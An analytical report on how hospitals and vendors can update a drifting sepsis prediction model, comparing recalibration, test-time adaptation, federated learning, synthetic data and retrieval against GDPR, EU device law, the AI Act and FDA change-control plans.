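Estimating two numbers may still take a lot of data. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) studied a readmission model used at three Tennessee hospitals and applied a strict sample-size guideline.

| Hospital | Records needed | Records available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
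| Rural hospital 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Rural hospital 2 | 15,299 | 905 |

When the rural hospitals recalibrated on their own records, their calibration moved closer to the ideal but varied more. Pooling all three hospitals' records did not help, because 88% to 97% of the pooled records came from the urban centre.

Given these figures, the sepsis vendor's request for 20,000 admissions may not be excessive. The rule of thumb suggests only 2,000 to 4,000 for checking a model, but a precise recalibration might need about 20,000. Neither the check nor the recalibration would need the notes.

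Some corrections need no individual records. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) predicts antibiotic resistance and adjusts its output to the share of resistant infections at each hospital. If resistance is 20% in the training data and 10% locally, a is logit(10%) − logit(20%), or about −0.8. The adjustment improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged. The researchers used the true local share, which a hospital would have to estimate from past results. The method would not help the sepsis model, because the true sepsis rate stayed at 5% and a would be 0.

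Fitting a and b to patients' scores and outcomes still processes health data, so the hospital needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception, though it has a stronger case for this than for fine-tuning.

### Adapting at the moment of use

Some models can adjust to new equipment while they score patients, without knowing any outcomes. The simplest way is to update the normalisation statistics, the averages and spreads that a network uses to put its signals on a common scale:

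normalised value = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose lactate had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the training data, and the new analyser reads 20% too high. A patient whose true value is 3.2 now shows 3.84, so the model treats her as 1.84 standard deviations above average instead of 1.2. If the software re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from recent patients, they become 2.4 and 1.2, and her normalised value returns to (3.84 − 2.4) ÷ 1.2 = 1.2.

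The same calculation does harm when the patients have changed rather than the analyser. If an outbreak fills the ward with sicker people, their high lactate becomes the new average and the model stops treating it as a warning sign.

#### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step. Tent reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

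entropy = −sum over all outcomes of (probability × ln probability)

For a yes-or-no outcome, a 50% prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90% prediction 0.33. Tent works as follows:

1. A batch of new cases arrives, and the software re-estimates the normalisation statistics from it.
2. The model makes its predictions.
3. The program calculates how the entropy would change with each layer's scale and shift, which together make up less than 1% of the parameters.
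4. It adjusts those numbers to make the predictions more confident, and the next batch goes through the adjusted model.

On deliberately degraded photographs, the error rate fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with new statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. On a harder task, where a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

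Confidence is also a questionable goal for a risk model. A well-calibrated sepsis model should predict 30% for a patient with a 30% risk, but lowering the entropy of its predictions pushes that figure towards zero. Tent could therefore worsen the calibration that the hospital wants to improve.

#### Small and skewed batches

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that test-time adaptation can fail when batches are small, when several kinds of change occur together, or when one class dominates. They traced much of the trouble to batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from a representative batch. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that methods using these statistics fell to nearly the level of random guessing on one data set at the smallest batch sizes. If 5% of patients had sepsis, 36%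 of batches of 20 patients would contain no sepsis cases.

Niu and colleagues also saw models collapse, giving every case the same answer. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) explain that a new scanner or stain can move the images of one class across the model's decision boundary, so the model already favours the other class before it adapts. Entropy minimisation then pulls uncertain cases towards the favoured class, and each update strengthens that bias. The team trained a model on breast-tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from two other hospitals.

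| New hospital | True share of tumour images | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At hospital 5, the adapted model would have missed every tumour. The proposed remedy, which gives less weight to cases from the class the model predicts most often, prevented this failure. It treats the classes as equally important, so a vendor would have to test it separately on sepsis, where 95% of patients belong to one class.

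#### Results across medical images

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*. The models outlined organs, tumours or other structures. The table gives Dice scores for two of the seven kinds of image.

| Image type | Dice without adaptation | Tent | Best method | Methods that improved Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
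| Retina | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 15 of 20 |
| Bowel tissue under a microscope | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 6 of 20 |

The method that performed best on both changes the new images to resemble those from the original hospital. This is similar to converting the new lactate readings to the old scale, and staff can inspect it more easily than a change in parameters. A hospital cannot tell in advance which method will help, so it needs some cases with known outcomes for testing, even if the method learns without them.

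#### What the hospital keeps

The software uses only data that the hospital already processes to treat the patient, and it does not have to store them. If it restores the original parameters after each batch, the model retains nothing from the patients' data, but it cannot build on what it learned from earlier batches.

If the changes to the model accumulate, the hospital is retraining it. Tent updates the model after making a prediction, so each patient's data mainly help later patients, and the hospital has to justify that use. It must also tell patients in advance, because an immediate update leaves them no time to object. Salem and colleagues could learn most from updates on single records, so the hospital should not give outsiders successive versions of the model. A device that changes itself during use also raises questions about approval.

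### Source-free adaptation

Source-free adaptation moves a model to a new hospital without the original training data. *DDFP* (2025) describes the ingredients as a trained model and unlabelled data from the new site. A typical method for X-rays would work like this:

1. The vendor sends the model to the new hospital.
2. The model labels the hospital's own images.
3. The program keeps the labels that look most reliable, called pseudo-labels.
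4. It trains the model on them and repeats the process with the improved model.

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, one method of this kind raised the Dice score for bowel tissue from 0.803 to 0.844. *Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* (2025) starts with easy images and gradually adds harder ones, so that early mistakes do less damage.

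The weakness is that a model can learn from its own errors. If the sepsis model's scores are too high because of the new analyser, its pseudo-labels will contain too many sepsis cases, and training on them will reinforce the mistake. A hospital that records who developed sepsis can use those outcomes instead, which is ordinary fine-tuning without the vendor's old data. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* similarly used local data to adapt a prediction model that had lost accuracy in nursing homes. This restored much of the lost accuracy, with smaller gains from each further addition of data, but performance stayed below the original level.

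Sometimes the original model contributes little. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* found that models predicting when patients leave intensive care did slightly better when trained from scratch at each new site. In Amsterdam, they scored 0.823 when trained from scratch and 0.815 when adapted from the American model. Discharge depends on free beds and local policy, which a model trained elsewhere cannot capture. For predicting death, the study recommends adapting the existing model.

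#### Does privacy law make it necessary?

Papers on source-free adaptation often present it as a response to privacy law. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) says the original data are unavailable "due to patient privacy regulations", and *SRPL-SFDA* (2025) says the approach avoids potential violations of privacy policies.

Germany's section 6 largely stops a hospital from passing treatment records to third parties, so a vendor often cannot send one hospital's records to another. But the GDPR itself allows a project to use both hospitals' records if the project meets the regulation's conditions. The law is also not the only obstacle, since Wang and colleagues list bandwidth and profit alongside privacy as reasons a developer might distribute a model without its data.

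The method protects the original patients only to the extent that the model doesn't reveal their data. *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that attackers can reconstruct training data from a model once its parameters are shared. The vendor may therefore be disclosing those patients' data when it sends the model.

Source-free adaptation does not protect the privacy of patients at the new hospital, because it trains on their records. Those records are personal data even without labels, so the new hospital needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, and it has to test the adapted model for memorisation.

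### Federated learning

Several hospitals can train one model together without pooling their records. The EDPS's *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) describes a round with a central server:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the changes to them.
4. The server combines the results into one model.
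5. It sends the combined model to all the hospitals, and the next round starts.

The server usually combines the results by averaging each parameter, with more weight for hospitals that have more patients. If three hospitals with 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 patients arrive at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 for one parameter, the new value is:

(0.5 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.80) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.53

#### Who gains

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with training at each hospital alone, federated learning raised the average AUROC by 0.060 for a small neural network, 0.053 for a model built from decision trees and only 0.002 for logistic regression. The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

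*Exploring the limits of localization*, a study of kidney injury after surgery across an American research network, found that a federated model outperformed each hospital's own model in the vast majority of cases. The benefit was again largest at hospitals with fewer cases.

*Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* also compared federated training with pooled training. The models measured the slope of the sacrum, a bone at the base of the spine, on images from several hospitals. The table shows the average error in degrees.

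| Hospital | Own data only | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD (few images) | 16.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| IST (few images) | 11.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| BOR (more images) | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| BCN (more images) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

Errors varied widely between patients, so the small differences between federated and pooled training mean little. The improvement at the two small hospitals is much clearer.

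A large hospital may gain nothing from federated learning on its own patients. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, models at two Florida centres predicted which patients would need a long stay in intensive care. At the Jacksonville centre, the local model reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the federated model 0.87. Federated training was more useful for transferring a model between centres, because the other centre's local model scored only 0.82 at Jacksonville.

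The hospital with 20,000 admissions resembles the larger centres. Federated training would also not correct for its new analyser unless the other hospitals had changed theirs in the same way, so the hospital might still need to recalibrate the model afterwards.

#### What shared updates can reveal

Model updates are calculated from patient records, and sometimes the calculation runs backwards. For a logistic-regression sepsis model, the gradient from a single patient has a simple form, where y is 1 if she developed sepsis and 0 if she did not:

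gradient for the baseline = predicted risk − y

gradient for each input = (predicted risk − y) × the input's value

Suppose the model gave a 10% risk to a 71-year-old patient who developed sepsis, and her lactate was 3.2. The gradients are −0.9 for the baseline, −2.88 for lactate and −63.9 for age. Anyone who receives them can divide the lactate and age gradients by the baseline gradient to get 3.2 and 71. With 200 patients in the batch, the server receives only the total of their gradients, and simple division no longer recovers a patient's values.

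For neural networks, an attacker uses gradient inversion, starting with a made-up image and changing it until the gradient it would produce matches the one the hospital sent. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended such attacks to large batches, to leaks that build up over many rounds, and to text.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested how well the attack works against modern image models. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn from what it receives. Reconstructing even a single image appeared improbable for models in realistic configurations. One of three object-detection models became vulnerable, but only when the hospitals used an unusual training mode.

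Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated-learning software, but they state the limits of their result clearly. It does not cover attackers who already know what the data look like, or servers that tamper with the model. Ziller and colleagues' tampering attack reconstructed every liver scan when training included no noise. Valadi and colleagues also studied only images and leave open whether the finding applies to other data. The sepsis model uses a table of laboratory values, so the result gives little reassurance about that model.

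#### The Swedish pilot

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined a federated learning project in 2022 and published its findings in March 2023. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY concluded that each organisation appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it also concluded that combining the two models would disclose personal data between the organisations, because either could, with difficulty, obtain the other's data through membership inference or model inversion. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

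Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended. They suggest that a better understanding of gradient inversion would help such projects, but in its English summary IMY names attacks on the trained model, which Valadi and colleagues did not test. They also say that Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning when organisations assess the risks properly.

Privacy also depends on the number of partners. In a federation of two equally weighted hospitals, each can work out the other's parameters from the average. If hospital A sent 0.50 and the average is 0.62, hospital B must have sent 0.74. Encryption that shows the server only the total would not prevent this. With ten hospitals, each can work out only the combined contribution of the other nine.

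The EDPS warns against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises organisations to assess what an attacker could learn from gradients, a single participant's update and changes over time. It recommends combining federated learning with other protections, such as adding noise to the updates.

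Each hospital therefore needs a legal basis for its local training and, if its updates are personal data, another for sending them. In Germany, the section 6 ban on passing data to third parties could then apply to the updates. Erasure is also harder, because removing one patient's data exactly means repeating every training round since her record was first used, with all the hospitals taking part. No one can inspect all the records together, so a hospital that codes sepsis differently from its partners may go unnoticed.

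### Synthetic data

A generator trained on real records produces artificial ones, which a hospital can use to update its model. Brown and colleagues tested this for small hospitals with too few records to recalibrate. They used American intensive-care data to simulate a network of hospitals, then made up the shortfall with synthetic records or repeated copies of real ones. Synthetic records from neural networks improved calibration most.

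Repeating real records had mixed results at the actual Tennessee hospitals. It improved calibration at the hospital with 3,187 records. At the one with 905, each record had to appear about 17 times and calibration did not improve in the same way, probably because the formula fitted those few patients too closely.

Synthetic records cannot contain more information about a hospital's patients than the generator received. A generator trained on admissions from before the new analyser arrived will produce records with the old lactate values. To reflect the new values, it has to train on the deployment data that the vendor hoped to avoid using.

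Training the generator on real patient records still needs a lawful basis, and the generator may reproduce those records, as image generators did with patient scans. In one arrangement Brown and colleagues studied, the small hospitals give their records to the main hospital, which trains a shared generator. This avoids training several generators but pools the patient data again.

The hospital can share the synthetic records freely if they pass the EDPB's anonymity test. Otherwise, each recipient must be able to justify holding them.

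### Retrieval beside an unchanged model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model use new information without retraining. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) notes that this leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The vendor's notes tool could use RAG, but the sepsis model could not, because it takes a fixed list of values rather than a prompt.

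Retrieval makes erasure much simpler because nobody has to retrain the model. If a patient successfully objects, the hospital deletes her notes from the store and its search index, and later answers cannot draw on them. Copies may remain in logs and backups.

The evidence that retrieval helps depends on the search method. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested four models already fine-tuned for medicine. Their average accuracy was 67% both without retrieval and with ordinary retrieval from online sources. It rose to 75% with a method that searched and reasoned in several steps. The questions were exam-style, so the result does not show that searching patient records would improve care.

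A model's answers depend on the quality of the documents it retrieves. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), five language models gave worse answers to health questions when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. Hospital notes often contradict each other, for example when a doctor copies an old diagnosis forward after a colleague has ruled it out.

The store holds patients' notes in full, and the model can repeat them. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) tested this with a store of medical dialogues and prompts that asked the model to repeat everything it had been given. A defence that alters how the model chooses its words cut the number of prompts that extracted stored text from 264 to 127 for one model and from 235 to 168 for another. Many leaks remained, so the hospital also has to control which records the search can reach.

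The legal position depends on whose notes the software retrieves. If a doctor asks about a patient and the search covers only that patient's notes, the hospital can rely on the healthcare exception, as it does when the doctor opens the file. If the search covers other patients, it uses their records for someone else's treatment and may show them to staff who have no reason to see them. The hospital must also check where the model runs, because every prompt sends the retrieved notes there.

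### The methods compared

| Method | Patient data moved | Patient data retained in the model | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | None outside the hospital | Almost none; two fitted numbers | Equal to or better than refitting in Schnellinger and colleagues; hard for small hospitals |
| Adaptation during use | None outside the hospital if the model runs there | None if the software resets the model; otherwise possible traces in the adjusted parameters | Mixed; Tent helped on retinal images and did harm on bowel tissue in Yu and colleagues |
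| Source-free adaptation | The original model, which may contain traces of its training data | Possible traces of both the original and the new patients | Gains on some images; weak when the model's own labels are wrong |
| Federated learning | Model updates in every round | Possible traces of patients from all hospitals | Strong at small hospitals in Wichmann and colleagues; little or none at some large ones |
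| Synthetic data | Artificial records, and real ones if another hospital trains the generator | Possible traces of any real records that the generator copied | Better calibration in the simulation by Brown and colleagues |
| Retrieval | Retrieved notes, sent to wherever the model runs | None from the store; the notes stay there in full | Accuracy up from 67% to 75% with multi-step search of online sources; no gain with ordinary search |

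## Device and AI rules on changing a medical model

A hospital can be barred from using a retrained model even if the retraining complied with privacy law. The sepsis model is a medical device, and its certificate covers the version that independent assessors examined. Changing the model can require a new assessment, even if the change fixes a fault and uses very little patient data.

### What counts as a significant change to a device

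Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated. Most AI devices fall into class IIa or above and so need one, according to Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*.

The MDR has no single test for a significant change. The term comes from its transitional rules, under which a device with an older certificate loses its extra time on the market if the manufacturer significantly changes its design or intended purpose. For devices certified under the MDR itself, the manufacturer's duty depends on the risk class. In the highest class, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. In lower classes, the manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to its quality system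 or device range. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the working definitions are largely found in notified bodies' own procedures and contracts.

Annex VI requires a manufacturer to assign a new device identifier when it changes the software's original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, for example by modifying an algorithm. Bug fixes and security patches count as minor revisions. The annex does not mention retrained parameters. A retrained sepsis model runs the same code with different parameters, but those parameters determine every score, so the vendor would struggle to call the update a bug fix.

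Recalibration can also change how a device performs. Suppose the sepsis model alerts nurses at a risk of 15%. With the correction a = −0.7, a patient who used to score 20% now scores 11% and triggers no alert. This is the intended result if the new analyser had inflated her score, but otherwise nurses get no alert for a patient at real risk.

The rules also affect who should make the change. Article 16 of the MDR gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. The AI Act similarly treats a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer. Retraining by the hospital for its own use had the strongest case under privacy law, but it could make the hospital a manufacturer under device law. The hospital can avoid this if the vendor builds local recalibration or fine-tuning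 into the certified product and the hospital follows the instructions.

### Substantial modifications under the AI Act

A medical device that contains AI and needs a notified body generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that:

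- the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and
- affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose.

Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The exemption does not explicitly cover a vendor that retrains a model offline and ships a new version every year. That vendor can instead rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes covered by the initial assessment.

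The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), published questions and answers on the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act. RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI* reports the group's view that changes planned and assessed in advance are not substantial modifications, and should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. For unplanned changes, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* notes that the two laws have separate tests and a vendor has to apply both. The MDCG's answer helps vendors, but it has less force than a statutory exemption, and the MDR contains none for planned changes.

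The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties and set several related deadlines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The new permission to use sensitive data against bias |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law and other product laws already protect people well enough to limit AI Act duties |
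| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products listed in Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

If the vendor's sepsis model is on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design, which the original AI Act's recitals equate with a substantial modification. One unplanned round of fine-tuning could therefore trigger all the duties, which gives the vendor a reason not to retrain a drifting model. The 2030 deadline for systems used by public authorities limits this incentive, at least if a public hospital counts as a public authority.

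### The American change control plan

The United States has a more developed procedure. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan contain:

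1. **A description of the modifications.** It lists the specific changes and states whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.
2. **A modification protocol.** It explains how the manufacturer will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, decide whether the new version is good enough, and release it.
3. **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

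The FDA expects a plan to cover a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. A plan to "improve the model with new data" would be too vague. If the new version fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

Caption Health, whose software guides staff through a heart ultrasound, was an early user of a plan covering future modifications. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before Congress had acted on such plans. Approval of a plan concerns safety and effectiveness and does not give the manufacturer any right to patients' records.

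### The proposed revision of the EU device rules

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed similar plans for Europe in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need prior approval, those that need only prior notice, and those that need neither. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body could agree a change control plan, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes this as preparation for devices that adapt. Baker McKenzie warns of a delay even after adoption, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

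The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. Its members have a commercial interest in those checks, but a change plan does depend on competent review before the manufacturer uses it.

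The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that most of the Act would no longer apply to them directly. Parliament sought the same change in March 2026 during the talks on the AI Omnibus, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The final regulation moved only machinery to Section B.

### Duties that need deployment data

The AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to do several things that are difficult without patients' records:

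- **Monitoring.** Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. To measure calibration, the vendor needs scores and outcomes.
- **Representative data.** Under Article 10, training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is used, and must reflect the setting. Records from before the new analyser arrived no longer fully do so.
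- **Feedback loops.** Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the data for later training.

A sepsis model can easily create such a loop. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Nurses act on the alerts, and early antibiotics prevent 15 cases. The records then show 25 cases among the 100, and a model retrained on them learns a risk of 25% instead of 40%. The more cases staff prevent, the more the next version underestimates the risk without treatment. To correct for this, the vendor needs more data about each patient, including whether they triggered an alert and what treatment followed.

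These duties do not give the hospital a general permission to process the data. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from the exceptions in Articles 4a and 59. The hospital still needs a legal basis and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR for every use. The duty to monitor, like the MDR's rules on collecting data after sale, supports checking the model much more strongly than training it.

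Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers to reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, including healthcare, in supervised test programmes called regulatory sandboxes. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. But sandboxes are for innovative systems not yet on the market, so they suit a new notes model better than the yearly retraining of a deployed one.

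### The permission to correct bias

Article 4a applies when a provider or user needs sensitive data to find and correct bias. It replaced Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Hospitals that use such systems can now rely on it too, as can providers and users of other AI. To check whether the sepsis model misses more cases in one ethnic group, the hospital would have to meet these conditions:

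| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot achieve the purpose | It must first consider whether such data would reveal the bias |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art protection | Staff replace patient numbers with codes and block other uses of the file |
| Strict, documented access | Only authorised staff with confidentiality duties open the file |
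| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The hospital runs the check itself and sends the vendor only group results |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Staff must assemble the data again to check a later update |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | The hospital explains why other data would not do |

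The main uncertainty is how far "correction" extends. If the model misses cases in one group because its training data contained few such patients, the natural remedy is to train it on more of their health records. Article 4a could cover that if no less intrusive method would work. It would not cover a fault that affects everyone equally, such as the analyser's high lactate readings. A vendor that labelled every update "bias correction" would also have to comply with the ban on sharing, even though it usually gets its data from hospitals.

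In a January 2026 opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS had urged legislators to keep the strict-necessity test and define the scope clearly, National Law Review reported. The final text requires strict necessity in both parts of the article. However, if the device reform moves devices to Section B, the permission in Article 4a would no longer apply to high-risk medical AI unless legislators add an equivalent rule.

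### Credit scoring has the same problem

Banks have long faced a similar conflict. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own models to calculate its capital must validate them regularly by comparing predicted default rates with actual ones. The data must represent the bank's borrowers, and estimating defaults generally requires at least five years of history. The bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to a model but only has to notify the supervisor of smaller changes, much like the categories in the device proposal.

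Data law limits what banks and credit agencies can keep and use. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled against German credit agencies that stored records of people's release from debt for three years, although the public insolvency register kept them for six months. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using special-category data to assess applicants for consumer loans. Bank statements can easily reveal such data through payments to a clinic or a church.

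Credit models also have a feedback loop. A bank learns whether approved applicants repay but never learns what rejected applicants would have done, so retraining can preserve an old mistake. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and a bank can use Article 4a to test for bias, but this is rarely easy because most banks do not record ethnicity.

### The hospital's plan for future updates

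The hospital's model has already drifted. If the vendor's original assessment contained no plan for changes, the vendor cannot add one afterwards to exempt this correction. It would have to agree the correction with its notified body, and could submit a plan for later ones at the same time. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Recalibration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
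| What may change | Only a (from −1 to 1) and b (from 0.8 to 1.25) | The parameters; inputs, predicted outcome and intended use stay the same |
| Trigger | Average predicted risk reaches 1.5 times the observed rate over 4,000 admissions | Recalibration fails its test, or the AUROC falls below 0.75 |
| Data | Scores and outcomes, on the hospital's server | Laboratory values and outcomes, without notes |
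| Tests before use | Calibration on later admissions, overall and by patient group | The same tests, plus the AUROC, a comparison with the old version and a membership test |
| Release | A senior doctor approves the new values | The new version runs silently beside the old one for four weeks before the vendor releases it |
| If a test fails | The old values stay, and the vendor investigates | The old version stays, and the vendor consults the notified body |

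The new analyser would trigger recalibration, because the predicted risk of 9% is 1.8 times the true rate of 5%. The correction of a = −0.7 is within the agreed range. If the hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, it needs about ten weeks to collect 4,000 admissions with the new analyser. That sample would include about 200 sepsis cases, enough for a basic check, but collecting enough for a precise recalibration could take most of a year. The vendor can shorten the wait by planning how to convert lactate readings from each new analyser, which requires paired laboratory samples but no sepsis outcomes.

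Fine-tuning on the notes would fall outside this plan because it adds a new kind of input. The vendor would need a separate assessment, and the hospital would need a stronger justification under privacy law. A notified body that accepts the fine-tuning protocol does not decide whether the vendor may have the records, so the plan should name the data source and legal basis for each change, and a fallback if hospitals refuse to share.

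The plan should also cover the removal of patient records. If a patient's erasure request succeeds and the vendor has to retrain without her record, the resulting model is a changed device. A notified body could take longer than the GDPR's one-month deadline to review a change outside the plan. The vendor can reduce that delay by listing retraining on the same data without the removed records as a planned change, with the same tests as any other fine-tuning.
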